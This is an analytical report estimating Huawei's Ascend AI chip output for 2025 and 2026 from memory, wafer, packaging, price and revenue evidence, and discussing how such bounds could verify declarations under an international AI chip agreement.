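Asia Times describes China's packaging industry as relatively immune to American restrictions. Packaging is also spread across more companies than scanners, which have one dominant supplier, or HBM, most of which comes from three. An analyst would have to follow SJ Semiconductor, JCET, Tongfu, Huatian, Forehope and probably several private firms. Each company's total capacity would still be a poor guide to how many accelerators it packages, because a line that makes bumps for accelerators can make them for phone or car chips instead.

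The interposers may also come from elsewhere. They contain no transistors, so a fab with old equipment can make them. SJ Semiconductor increasingly uses interposers supplied by its customers, so its own wafer count may not include them.

Export records are less useful here than for lithography. According to Epoch AI's survey of tools for stacking chips, machines that cut and bond dies face no export controls, and those that grind wafers face only limited restrictions. Exporters therefore need few licences that would name the buyer. The main exceptions are tools that make the vertical copper channels. American controls cover the copper-filling machines and Lam Research's etchers, but Tokyo Electron's etchers are exempt. China is also developing substitutes. The toolmaker Naura, for example, introduced a hybrid bonder in March 2026.

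Analysts are left with equipment makers' sales, which can reveal little, as Besi's figures show. China's share of Besi's sales rose from 27% to 45% during 2025. If sales to other countries stayed constant, Chinese purchases grew 2.2-fold. But the share would have risen just as much if Chinese purchases had stayed constant and sales elsewhere had fallen by 55%. Besi's worldwide orders more than doubled over the year to a record €250 million in the fourth quarter, which suggests strong demand but does not show where the machines went.

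The number of Besi machines sold to China would not be enough to estimate packaging capacity either. Besi is best known for hybrid bonders, but SJ Semiconductor's standard interposer process uses microbumps. The plants could double their Ascend output with ordinary bonding machines, without ordering any more hybrid bonders from Besi.

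## Combined estimates for 2025 and 2026

Memory probably set the limit on Huawei's output in 2025. In 2026 it still limits the chips that use HBM, but about half of the Ascends Huawei plans to ship don't use HBM. The table shows how many accelerators each input could support in each year if Huawei kept to that year's estimated mix of models and 80% of packages worked.

| Input | 2025 bound | Multiple of 805,000 | 2026 bound | Multiple of 1.5 million |
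|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 0.8 to 1.25 million | 1.0 to 1.6 | 750,000 chips with HBM; no limit on the 950PR | |
| Packaging | no separate estimate | | 1.9 to 3.8 million | 1.3 to 2.5 |
| Logic dies | 1.2 to 2.1 million | 1.5 to 2.6 | 1.3 to 9.4 million | 0.9 to 6.3 |
| Scanners bought in 2024 | 25 to 58 million | 30 to 70 | 47 to 92 million | 30 to 60 |

These ranges come from competing estimates, so they are not strict upper bounds. The scanner row is based on the assumption that the 90 machines were used only for advanced logic, and its two ends use the two defect densities for SMIC. The packaging range runs from half of SJ Semiconductor's expansion to all of it.

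For 2025, the low HBM figure is Patel and colleagues' forecast, and the high figure is Epoch AI's count of the stockpile plus its estimate of smuggling. The high figure is slightly above the lowest estimate for logic, so logic may have been the scarcer input. Memory is still more likely, because Huawei seems to have made far fewer chips than even the lowest logic estimate would allow.

The logic range for 2026 is very wide because estimates of SMIC's capacity differ so much. At the low end, China starts 20,000 advanced wafers a month, phones take about half of them, and yields are poor. Huawei would have enough new dies for only 1.3 million accelerators, slightly fewer than Epoch AI expects it to make. Stored dies could cover the difference. If Huawei used them for all the 910Cs, SMIC would need to start at most 4,400 wafers a month for the other accelerators.

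*Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reported in September that Huawei still cannot keep up with demand. Actual output should therefore be fairly close to what the scarcest inputs allow.

### What the 2025 figures count

Kessler's estimate of 200,000 chips, the official American figure for 2025, is about a quarter of the main outside estimates. He gave it at a hearing on 12 June, according to the House of Representatives' record, *Bureau of Industry and Security Fiscal Year 2026 Budget* (2025).

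According to Colaco, Kessler was describing production capacity, meaning how many chips Huawei could make. Patel and colleagues' 805,000 is a forecast of units shipped, published with almost four months of the year left. Epoch AI's 800,000 is a later estimate of units produced. These differences in definition can't explain the gap, since a company's capacity should be at least as large as its output. If Kessler meant dies instead of finished accelerators, the gap would be even wider.

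Bloomberg's *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, published in September 2025, cites people familiar with Huawei's plans as saying the company would have up to 1 million Ascend dies that year, including dies already in inventory. About 300,000 of the finished chips would be 910Cs, which use two dies each. That leaves at most 400,000 dies for single-die 910Bs, for a total of at most 700,000 accelerators.

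This is hard to reconcile with Patel and colleagues' forecast. The 805,000 units they forecast would contain about 1.46 million working dies, and 653,000 of the units would be 910Cs, more than twice Bloomberg's number. Either Huawei made many more chips than it had projected, or the forecast was too high.

Bloomberg also reported that Huawei had told customers it was ready to sell them 200,000 910Cs by the end of the year, and that Huawei was reserving another 100,000 for its own cloud business and possibly some state projects. American officials may have arrived at Kessler's figure of 200,000 by counting only the chips on offer to customers. This is a guess based on two matching numbers, but it would explain much of the gap.

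Other published figures for 2025 were also well below 800,000. An earlier Epoch AI article gave Huawei's reported target as 400,000 units of the 910B and 910C combined. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, used 800,000 as a "very aggressive" assumption and said it was double the highest public estimate. That comparison cannot have included SemiAnalysis's estimate.

Revenue gives a rough check that does not depend on counting inputs. Huawei's AI chips brought in $7.5 billion in 2025, according to a Financial Times report that Arámburo summarised for Reuters. If Huawei sold 200,000 chips, the average price was $37,500, close to the $40,000 that Epoch AI gives for Nvidia's much more powerful B300. If it sold 800,000, the average was about $9,400, less than half the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for the Ascend 950DT. An average of $15,000 would imply 500,000 chips. Huawei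 could have made more chips than the revenue implies, because those it keeps for its own cloud may not count as sales.

Kessler's figure is almost certainly too low as an estimate of all the Ascends made in 2025. The 800,000 figure is possible but may be too high, given both Bloomberg's die count and the revenue. A range of 500,000 to 800,000 fits the evidence better than any single number.

### How the 1.5 million for 2026 adds up

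Epoch AI estimates 2026 production by adding up four sources of memory:

| Model | Memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | probably close to LPDDR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | stockpiled HBM, plus HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

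The 950PR accounts for half of the units, 43% of the computing power and about 31% of the memory bandwidth. Chips with foreign HBM make up a third of the units but provide 43% of the computing power, because a 910C is equivalent to more H100s than a 950 is. If foreign HBM had run out at the end of 2025, the total would be 990,000 units, equal to about 500,000 H100s.

In this forecast, Huawei's output is just under 4% of Nvidia's at the median and reaches 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals. If Nvidia produces the 23 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's median forecast, 6% would be about 1.4 million, or 57% more than the median for Huawei. Huawei's upper limit could be lower, because the 6% may combine a high estimate for Huawei with a low one for Nvidia.

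#### Huawei's own plans

Epoch AI supports its estimate by citing a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. The two figures agree partly because both rely on Huawei's plans. Epoch AI's figure of 750,000 for the 950PR is a shipping target, also reported by Capacity, rather than a calculation from memory or wafers. Only Epoch AI's estimate for the other 750,000 units provides a check on Huawei's plan.

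Plans can also change quickly. In September 2025, Bloomberg's sources expected Huawei to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and 100,000 of a new chip with four dies, probably the 950DT. Those 700,000 accelerators are less than half the later target. They would contain 1.6 million dies, which matches the total Bloomberg reported. If two of the four dies in the new chip handle input and output, as in the 950, only 1.4 million of those dies do the main computing.

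The plan for 600,000 910Cs would have needed 6 million HBM stacks at an 80% packaging yield. Epoch AI's estimates of the remaining stockpile and the memory smuggled in 2025 total only about 4.3 million. Huawei may have had more memory than Epoch AI thinks, or it may have expected fewer packages to fail. It may also have cut back 910C production when the 950PR became available.

The Council on Foreign Relations assumed an even higher total, 2 million Huawei chips in 2026, to show that Huawei would remain far behind Nvidia even if production went very well. The figure was chosen to test that argument, so it should carry little weight as a forecast.

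#### A much lower estimate

The Substrate forecasts that China will acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. Most of these are imported or smuggled Nvidia chips. Ascends made in China account for about 25%, or 80,000 B300-equivalents. Epoch AI's forecast for Ascends is higher, by an amount that depends on whether chips are compared in 8-bit or 4-bit arithmetic. In 8-bit arithmetic, a B300 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so Epoch AI's 880,000 H100-equivalents would equal nearly 390,000 B300s, almost five times The Substrate's 80,000. In 4-bit arithmetic, a B300 is 6.75 times as fast as an Ascend 950, so Epoch AI's 1.07 million 950s would equal about 160,000 B300s, twice The Substrate's 80,000.

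Epoch AI's estimate for chips with Chinese HBM alone is 240,000 units, equal to about 36,000 B300s by 4-bit speed and 53,000 by 8-bit speed. On both measures, The Substrate's figure lies between that estimate and Epoch AI's total, so much of the disagreement may be about the 950PR and imported memory. The Substrate's forecast of 7 million HBM stacks from CXMT is harder to reconcile with its low figure for Ascends, since that many stacks could support about a million 950DTs. The Substrate's two forecasts would be compatible if most of the stacks arrived too late for chips finished in 2026.

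### What the 2025 forecast got right

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei could not make 1 million Ascends in 2026 without access to more foreign HBM. They expected output to fall to the 250,000 to 300,000 units that CXMT's memory could support, not counting chips with slower memory.

Patel and colleagues' forecast for chips with Chinese HBM is so far consistent with Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000, although the estimate is for 950DTs instead of the 910Cs they expected. Epoch AI expects only 750,000 chips with HBM even when stockpiled and smuggled memory is included, so there was a shortage of HBM.

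The prediction that total output would fall looks wrong. The 950PR and the chips with Chinese HBM add up to 990,000 units, more than Patel and colleagues' total for 2025. The 280,000 910Cs that Epoch AI expects from the old HBM stockpile bring the total to 1.27 million. Huawei already had the memory for those 910Cs, so they did not need "more" foreign HBM, and the total exceeds the 1 million limit by about a quarter.

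Patel and colleagues correctly identified the scarce input, but they assumed that Huawei would keep using it in nearly every accelerator. The mistake is clearer if the limits are written out for each model. Let *a* be the number of 910Cs, *b* the number of 950DTs, *c* the number of 950PRs and *y* the packaging yield:

- 8a ≤ y × (16 GB HBM stacks)
- 4b ≤ y × (24 GB HBM stacks, for the smaller 950DT)
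- 2b + 2c ≤ y × (working 950 dies)

The 950PR appears only in the third line. A shortage of HBM can bring *a* and *b* close to zero without reducing *c*. A limit on one design, or on every design now in production, therefore doesn't necessarily apply to every design a company could make.

The third line still limits the 950PR. Suppose SMIC had 9,600 wafers a month left after making phone chips, and its yields were poor. If Huawei used stored dies for its 910Cs, it could make about 2 million 950PRs in a year in addition to the 950DTs in the forecast. If SMIC had to make the 910C dies too, the remaining wafers would be enough for only about 460,000 950PRs. These figures assume that all the lines can run SMIC's N+3 process, so the true limits could be lower.

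The 950PR cannot fully replace the 910C, but it still counts as an accelerator. A safer forecast would have set an upper bound on the number of chips with HBM, but not on the total. Huawei is still changing its designs, and Peddie reports that it has also split the Ascend 960 into two versions.

### The estimates share their inputs

Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis agree closely on 2025, but this is much weaker evidence than agreement between two independent counts would be. Epoch AI's model uses the same figure as SemiAnalysis for the HBM stockpile, 13 million stacks. It also uses SemiAnalysis's estimates of global HBM production and of how many wafers CXMT assigns to HBM. Its smuggling estimate relies on two distributors that SemiAnalysis had publicly accused.

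If the two estimates were equally accurate, averaging them would reduce the typical error by 29% if their errors were independent, but by less than 3% if their errors had a correlation of 0.9. Nobody has measured the correlation, but it is probably high for the parts of the forecast that depend on HBM. For example, an error in SemiAnalysis's stockpile count would affect both estimates.

Epoch AI applies a five-month delay to the output from CXMT's wafers, matches each type of memory to the chips that can use it, and includes the 950PR. Because of these choices, its total for 2026 is much higher than SemiAnalysis's, even though the two estimates share many inputs.

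The reports from Bloomberg, the Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times are more independent of SemiAnalysis, but they may share some sources with one another. They describe Huawei's plans, orders or revenue, and companies sometimes miss their targets. Bloomberg reported that Huawei had struggled to ship the 910C for much of 2025.

Huawei's expected revenue gives some support to the growth that Epoch AI forecasts. Arámburo reports that Huawei expects about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, 60% more than in 2025, based on orders it already has. Epoch AI expects the number of units to grow by 88%, but computing power grows by slightly under 60% if a 910B counts as half a 910C. Customers may be paying roughly in proportion to computing power. However, the revenue figures would fit lower production totals equally well if Epoch AI had overestimated both years by the same proportion.

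### From Huawei to all of China

Cambricon aims to deliver about 500,000 accelerators in 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. Up to 300,000 of them would be its most advanced models, the Siyuan 590 and 690. The target is more than three times Cambricon's 2025 output, which implies that it made fewer than about 170,000 accelerators that year.

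Adding Cambricon's target to Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei gives 2 million units for 2026. Hygon, MetaX, Moore Threads, Alibaba, Baidu and Biren also make AI chips, so China's total could be somewhat above 2 million if Huawei and Cambricon both meet their goals.

It is doubtful that both can do so. Epoch AI's assumptions leave companies other than Huawei with 2.6 million stacks from the original HBM stockpile and about 350,000 of CXMT's 2026 stacks. If Cambricon's 300,000 advanced chips use four to eight stacks each and 80% of packages work, they need 1.5 to 3 million stacks. At the upper end, Cambricon would need everything available to these companies, even if none of their stockpile had been used before 2026. Smuggled HBM could help, and Cambricon's remaining 200,000 chips may need less memory or a cheaper type.

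Logic wafers could also be in short supply. Tom's Hardware reports a yield of about 20% for Cambricon's largest dies. If those dies are as large as the 910C's, SMIC gets 16 good ones from each wafer, and the 300,000 chips require 2,000 to 3,900 wafers a month, depending on whether each chip has one die or two. Meeting Huawei's forecast would take another 5,500 to 10,800 if all the dies are new, and its phones require about 10,400. The total is 18,000 to 25,000 wafers a month.

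SMIC could supply this easily if it has the 45,000 wafers a month that Patel and colleagues estimated for the end of 2025. If Nikkei is right that all of China was making fewer than 20,000, there might not be enough wafers. A national estimate is therefore more sensitive to SMIC's capacity than an estimate for Huawei alone is, at least until Huawei uses up its stored dies.

The national total in H100-equivalents is probably closer to Huawei's than the unit counts suggest. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of domestic AI computing power at 80%, which implies about 1.1 million H100-equivalents for the country in 2026, including 220,000 from other companies. If Cambricon met its target of 500,000 accelerators, they would average at most 0.44 of an H100 each, even if those other companies made nothing else. Either Cambricon's target is too high, many of its chips are weak, or Huawei's share is below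 80%.

### Which assumptions matter most

The next table changes one assumption at a time in Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei. The ranges are judgments based on the evidence for each input, so their order matters more than the exact numbers.

| Assumption | Range | Total Ascends in 2026 | Width in units | Width in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese HBM ready in time | none to 4.5 million CXMT stacks | 1.26 to 1.96 million | 700,000 | 350,000 |
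| Smuggled HBM, 2025 and 2026 | none to twice the estimate | 1.27 to 1.73 million | 460,000 | 320,000 |
| Output of the 950PR | 500,000 to 900,000 | 1.25 to 1.65 million | 400,000 | 200,000 |
| Packaging yield | 70% to 90% | 1.31 to 1.69 million | 380,000 | 280,000 |
| Huawei's share of the stockpile | 70% to 90% | 1.37 to 1.63 million | 260,000 | 210,000 |
| Size of the stockpile | 10% below to 10% above | 1.40 to 1.60 million | 210,000 | 170,000 |
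| Stockpiled HBM in 2024 chips | Epoch AI's figure to 400,000 more 910Bs | 1.30 to 1.50 million | 200,000 | 160,000 |
| Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM | 65% to 85% | 1.47 to 1.53 million | 60,000 | 30,000 |

Chinese HBM comes first because CXMT was expanding from almost nothing, and a few months' difference in timing or a better yield changes its output severalfold. CXMT's trouble with HBM3 makes the low end more likely than the high end for 2026. Smuggling comes next, although its upper limit is the least certain number in the table.

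The 950PR falls from third to fifth when measured in computing power, because each chip adds only half as much as an H100. Packaging yield moves up to third because it affects the 910C most. The 950PR's range runs from a third below Huawei's target to a fifth above it.

Huawei's share of CXMT's output matters little in 2026 because CXMT makes so little HBM, but it will matter more as CXMT expands. The table omits SMIC's yield and the number of scanners because changing them doesn't affect the total as long as Huawei has spare logic dies. If SMIC's capacity were at the lowest estimates and Huawei had no stored dies, yield would become one of the most important assumptions.

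If the errors are independent, the combined range for 2026 is roughly 1.0 to 2.1 million Ascends. This comes from squaring the amount by which each assumption moves the estimate from 1.5 million, adding the squares and taking the square root, separately for the low and high ends. The range would be wider if the errors tend to go in the same direction, which is likely for the stockpile, smuggling and CXMT's output because so many of those estimates come from SemiAnalysis.

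## Evidence from finished chips

Finished chips can reveal that a count of inputs missed a factory or a smuggling route, which the calculation alone can't show. Suppose analysts calculate that Huawei had enough HBM for 400,000 accelerators, but its customers turn out to have 500,000 that contain HBM. Then either Huawei had more HBM than the analysts counted, or each accelerator needs less than they thought.

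A low count is less informative. Finding 200,000 chips would not refute an upper bound of 400,000, because Huawei may not have used all the inputs it had. The same count would be evidence against a middle estimate of 400,000 if the search for chips was thorough.

### Teardowns

A teardown can refute a claim about what is inside a chip or who made the parts. TechInsights (2025), a research firm, announced in August 2025 that it had completed its first analyses of a 910C. It later found TSMC logic dies and older Korean memory in "multiple samples", according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). The memory was HBM2E, and Samsung's and SK Hynix's parts were in two different samples, according to the Bloomberg text reposted in *华为昇腾910C芯片被曝使用台积电、三星和SK海力士的先进组件*.

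This shows that the 910C was not an entirely Chinese product in 2025. It also confirms that the chip can use HBM2E, which is an assumption behind the estimate of when Huawei's memory stockpile will run out.

A few samples provide much less evidence about the whole production run. If a fraction p of all 910Cs had SMIC dies, the chance that n randomly chosen samples would all have TSMC dies is (1 − p)ⁿ. Even if SMIC had supplied 63% of the run, three samples would have a 5% chance of all containing TSMC dies. An analyst would need 29 samples with no SMIC dies to conclude, with 95% confidence, that SMIC supplied less than a tenth of the run.

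Even those figures are optimistic, because a laboratory has to test whatever chips it can buy, and several may come from the same batch. Chips bought by mid-2025 also can't show whose dies Huawei used later, when it was running out of those made by TSMC.

The memory result is slightly more informative about quantities. By Patel and colleagues' figures, SK Hynix supplied at most about 12% of the stockpile. If 12% of 910Cs contained its memory, exactly one of two randomly chosen chips would have it 21% of the time, compared with 4% of the time if only 2% of 910Cs did. SK Hynix's contribution was therefore probably not negligible, though two chips are far too few to measure it.

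Serial numbers could make a small sample more useful. If Huawei numbered its chips in order from 1, and the highest number among k randomly sampled chips was m, total production would be below m × 20^(1/k) with 95% confidence. This upper bound is 4.5 times the highest number for a sample of two chips and 1.35 times for a sample of ten. Allied statisticians used serial numbers to estimate German tank production in the Second World War. A company can defeat the method by numbering its products at random.

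A teardown of the 950 series would settle questions that matter more to the forecasts. Epoch AI relied partly on a purported photograph to infer that the 950PR does not use HBM. If that inference is wrong, half of the chips in its 2026 forecast need a scarce input that the forecast does not count. Opening a 950DT could show who made its memory dies and whether the stacks are eight or twelve high. If the Huawei-branded memory contains Korean dies, analysts should count it as smuggled or stockpiled instead of Chinese-made.

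### Prices

Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that Huawei had raised the price of its most powerful accelerator by about 60% over the summer (*Huawei raised prices for its most powerful AI chip by 60%*). Reuters gave prices for three Ascend cards the same month. The table's earlier price for the 950DT is calculated from the 20% to 50% rise that Reuters reported.

| Card | Earlier price | September 2026 price |
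|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | 167,000 to 208,000 yuan in July | more than 250,000 yuan |
| Ascend 950PR | about 60,000 yuan in January | more than 80,000 yuan |
| Ascend 910C | about 90,000 yuan in January | more than 110,000 yuan |

The two reports may differ on the size of the increase because they start from different dates or contracts. Bloomberg's sources emphasised that demand exceeded supply, while Reuters' sources blamed HBM, which Chinese chipmakers increasingly buy on the grey market for several times what foreign buyers pay. Cambricon raised the indicated price of its next chip by 20% to 30%, and the smaller companies MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX made similar increases.

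The best evidence for a memory shortage is the price gap between the two versions of the 950. They have the same compute dies, but the 950DT costs about 170,000 yuan ($25,000) more. If logic were the only scarce input, the two chips should cost about the same. Divided among the 950DT's four HBM stacks, the gap is about $6,300 per stack, more than the $4,000 a Shenzhen broker quoted for a unit of HBM3E. Some of the gap is probably profit, since companies often charge much more for the better version of a product even when nothing is scarce.

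The other two price rises are harder to attribute to HBM. The 950PR's price rose by a third, although the chip probably contains no HBM. Ordinary DRAM has also become more expensive, and customers who cannot get a 950DT may be buying 950PRs instead. If the 910C's memory came from the 2024 stockpile, Huawei paid for it long ago, so the chip's higher price reflects what customers will pay rather than a higher cost.

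Competition from Nvidia has also weakened. Pan, Mo and Chen reported for Reuters in April 2026 that servers with Nvidia's B300 had nearly doubled in price in China, to about 7 million yuan, because of strong demand and a crackdown on smuggling. Higher Nvidia prices would make Ascends more valuable even if Huawei's output were growing as planned. Companies that can buy HBM legally seem to face a smaller increase from memory costs alone. Ford and King (2026) reported in *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* that some of Nvidia's largest customers learned in August that many of its servers would cost over 15% more.

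Prices therefore support the view that memory is the binding input, but they cannot show how many chips Huawei makes. A simple model of demand is:

Q = A ÷ Pᵉ

Q is the number of chips customers buy, A is the strength of demand, P is the price and e measures how sensitive buyers are to price. A 60% price rise means output fell relative to demand by 21% if e is 0.5, by 37% if it is 1 and by 61% if it is 2. Output could still have doubled, as long as demand grew faster. The same price rise could occur at 500,000 chips a year or at 1.5 million. But it would be hard to reconcile with a large unsold surplus of 950DTs.

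### Revenue

Dividing Huawei's revenue by its prices gives a rough count of chips sold. At the exchange rate Reuters used, a 910C cost about $13,400 in January 2026. If a 910B cost half as much, the 805,000 units that Patel and colleagues forecast for 2025 would have been worth about $9.8 billion. Huawei's reported AI chip revenue that year was $7.5 billion, which would correspond to about 620,000 units with the same mix of 910Bs and 910Cs.

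Adding the 100,000 chips that Huawei reportedly reserved for its own cloud and possibly some state projects brings the total to about 720,000. This supports the upper part of the 500,000 to 800,000 range and is far above Kessler's 200,000. The main weakness is that customers may have paid different prices during 2025. If the average price was 20% lower, the same revenue would correspond to about 770,000 chips, before adding any for Huawei's own use.

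Huawei expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, which is close to the value of only part of Epoch AI's forecast. The 750,000 950PRs and 430,000 910Cs in the forecast would bring in $12.5 billion at January prices. The forecast also includes 320,000 950DTs, which would add $8 billion to $10 billion at July prices.

The most likely explanation is timing. Huawei planned to start delivering the 950DT only in the fourth quarter, and most of its 2026 orders were for the 950PR, according to the Financial Times. Huawei may not have expected to sell many 950DTs before 2027. AI chip revenue above $20 billion in 2026 would support Epoch AI's total of 1.5 million units, while revenue near $12 billion would suggest that most of the 950DTs were late, unsold or kept by Huawei.

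### Market shares and announced clusters

A market share helps estimate production only if the market's size and definition are known. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20s, a chip weakened to comply with export rules, before sales stopped in April 2025. Those H20s provided only about 224,000 H100-equivalents of computing power. Patel and colleagues' figures for 2024 and 2025 add up to 1.3 million Ascends, which is fewer than the H20s but far more computing power in H100-equivalents. Whether Eric Xu is right that Ascend has passed Nvidia in China could therefore depend on whether the comparison uses chip count or computing power.

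Some sales figures are also partly based on estimates of inputs. Wccftech reported Mizuho's forecast that Huawei would sell more than 700,000 910-series chips in 2025. The forecast came with an estimate of SMIC's yield, so it is weaker evidence for the input estimates than a count of customers' purchases would be.

Large purchases can set a minimum for production. Iluvatar CoreX has doubled its shipments to ByteDance to 100,000 units in 2026, according to one of Reuters' sources. Huawei and Cambricon are both larger suppliers to ByteDance. If that ranking is by number of chips, each is supplying ByteDance with more than 100,000 this year. These figures are far too low to cast doubt on any of the main estimates for Huawei, but they show that a national count also has to include Iluvatar.

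The largest reported plan is for DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, to install at least 160,000 950DTs in a data centre under construction in Inner Mongolia. TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026) attributes this to a Bloomberg report relayed by another outlet. The plan would use half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Making that many chips would take 800,000 HBM stacks at an 80% packaging yield. If DeepSeek installed them all by the end of 2026, that would be strong evidence against the lowest estimates of Huawei's HBM supply. The plan alone is not strong evidence, because DeepSeek could receive the chips over several years or never.

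Adding the chips in announced clusters to the chips sold counts many of them twice. The same 160,000 chips could appear in Huawei's shipments, a server maker's sales, a data centre's published capacity and DeepSeek's plans. A cloud company and its tenant may both announce the same cluster. To get a reliable minimum, an analyst would have to count chips at only one stage, such as installation in data centres, and remove duplicate reports from owners and tenants.

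Chips also spend time between those stages, when they may be waiting for a building, power or networking equipment. Others never reach a customer. Nvidia had about 700,000 finished H200s in stock at the end of 2025, according to a Reuters report that Epoch AI cites. That equals 16% of all the units it sold that year. A count of Nvidia's sales or of installed chips would have missed them, and Huawei does not publish figures that would reveal a similar stock.

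### Calibration on companies that publish accounts

Researchers can test the same arithmetic on American chip designers, whose output is better known. Most do not disclose exact sales either, but Nvidia has disclosed more than the others, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI starts with estimated sales, assigns each chip's inputs to the earlier quarter when factories probably used them, and adds chips that were made but not sold. It then converts these totals into logic wafers, packaging wafers and HBM.

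It estimates the supply of each input separately. For logic, it divides TSMC's revenue from each process by an estimated wafer price. For packaging, it uses reported capacity. For HBM, it uses the memory makers' revenue and market shares. If the recipes and yields are right, the chips should not need more of any input than the world produced.

They pass this test for 2025 as a whole. Epoch AI ran 10,000 simulations and found about a 5% chance that the four designers' estimated use of HBM exceeded supply, and almost no chance that their estimated use of packaging did. But the test is much stricter for some inputs than for others. The median estimate is that the designers used about 90% of the HBM, so an estimate more than about 11% higher would have exceeded supply. The estimate for logic wafers is only about 10% of supply, so one nearly ten times as high would still have passed. The test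 can't detect recipes that underestimate the inputs.

As another check, the table compares Epoch AI's figures with estimates from SemiAnalysis, the bank JP Morgan and Global Semi Research. The last four rows are for packaging wafers.

| Quantity | Epoch AI | Other estimate | Epoch AI's difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC 3-nanometre wafers, 2025 | 1,278,000 | 1,185,000 (SemiAnalysis) | 8% higher |
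| Nvidia, 2024 | 187,000 | 192,000 (JP Morgan) | 3% lower |
| AMD, 2025 | 55,000 | 52,000 (JP Morgan) | 6% higher |
| Google, 2025 | 81,000 | 80,000 (Global Semi Research); 96,000 (JP Morgan) | 1% higher; 16% lower |
| Google, 2024 | 51,000 | 70,000 (JP Morgan) | 27% lower |

The largest disagreement is over Google, which uses its chips in its own data centres. Analysts have to infer its volumes partly from Broadcom, which helps make the chips. JP Morgan's figures cover all of Broadcom's packaging, which may include chips for other customers.

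Epoch AI's own results also depend on the method. It estimated the four designers' share of advanced logic in 2025 at 12% when it assumed that factories make the logic 16 weeks before a chip ships, and at 10% in another calculation that assumed 10 weeks. The two calculations also treat inventories differently.

#### Memory left for Chinese buyers

Subtracting the American designers' HBM use from world supply gives an upper limit on what everyone else could have bought. In the fourth quarter of 2024, just before the HBM controls took effect, that limit was about $2.65 billion in a $7.5 billion market. It fell to $940 million the next quarter, which fits the reports of Chinese stockpiling.

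The remainder also helps show when Chinese companies bought the stockpile. At $12 to $15 per gigabyte, the 13 million stacks would have cost $2.5 billion to $3.1 billion. Buying them all in the fourth quarter would have taken nearly all of the remainder or exceeded it. So the companies probably bought some earlier in the year, which strengthens the case that Huawei started 2026 with less of the stockpile than Epoch AI estimates.

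#### How wide the range should be for Huawei

Estimates become less certain as companies disclose less. ChinaTalk's 90% interval for China's legal purchases of foreign AI chips is 395,000 to 570,000 H100-equivalents, so the top is 1.4 times the bottom. Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* gives 113,000 to 191,000 for Nvidia's A100 in the first quarter of 2022, a ratio of 1.7. For Google's chips in the first quarter of 2026, the interval is 261,000 to 628,000, a ratio of 2.4. For one of Google's two models, the v6e, it is 29,000 to 229,000, a ratio of almost 8. Huawei's total is probably also easier to estimate than its split between the 950PR and the 950DT.

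Huawei publishes less than any of these companies, and the test on American designers does not validate the yields assumed for Huawei. Epoch AI assumes that 95% to 99% of packages made with TSMC's most mature process work, compared with 80% of Huawei's.

The combined range of 1.0 to 2.1 million Ascends for 2026 looks too narrow because it treats the errors as independent. The ratio of its upper end to its lower end is only 2.1. If every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.25, the range would be about 0.7 to 2.3 million, a ratio of 3.4. The true correlation is unknown, but a ratio of at least 3 seems reasonable for a year of Huawei's output, compared with 1.7 for a quarter of Nvidia's.

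## What the bounds could verify in an agreement on AI chips

Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit their AI chips, and each had to declare how many accelerators it made every year. American officials could check whether China's declared number was consistent with the inputs they knew about, even though they could not count the chips themselves.

### Testing a declaration

Let X be the declared output, B the upper bound from known inputs, and L the number of chips that outsiders can prove exist. The declaration is plausible if:

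L ≤ X ≤ B

A declaration above B is suspect because the country claims more chips than its known inputs could make. It may have a source of inputs that the other side has missed, or it may be exaggerating to win a higher limit later, if the agreement bases limits on past production. If the declaration is accurate, the other side can calculate the missing supply from the excess. For example, if China declared 200,000 more 950DTs than its known HBM could support, it would have needed about a million extra stacks, assuming four stacks per chip and an 80% packaging yield.

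If a country declares X chips, fewer than the upper bound B, it could be hiding up to B − X chips. The test cannot detect a declaration that is too low, which is the most likely way to cheat. Outsiders can refute a low declaration only by finding more chips than the country declared (L > X).

### A gap of 500,000 chips

If China declares 1.5 million accelerators for 2026 and the upper bound is 2 million, it could have hidden up to 500,000. In Epoch AI's forecast for 2026, the average Ascend is equivalent to about 0.59 of an H100, so 500,000 hidden chips would amount to about 290,000 H100-equivalents.

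The mix of hidden chips could differ from the average. If all of them were 910Cs, they would equal about 400,000 H100s. But they would need 5 million of the older HBM stacks, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had only 2.8 million left at the start of the year. The 950PR would be easier to make in secret because it probably needs no HBM. Half a million of them would equal 250,000 H100s and use about 1,300 to 2,000 logic wafers a month, which is 3% to 10% of China's advanced capacity, depending on whose estimate is right.

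Even a small part of this gap could be enough to break the limits in some proposed agreements. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to delay the development of AI that is much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. It would also require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. At a realistic but optimistic efficiency, 16 H100s would take two years to reach the training limit, while 290,000 would take about an hour.

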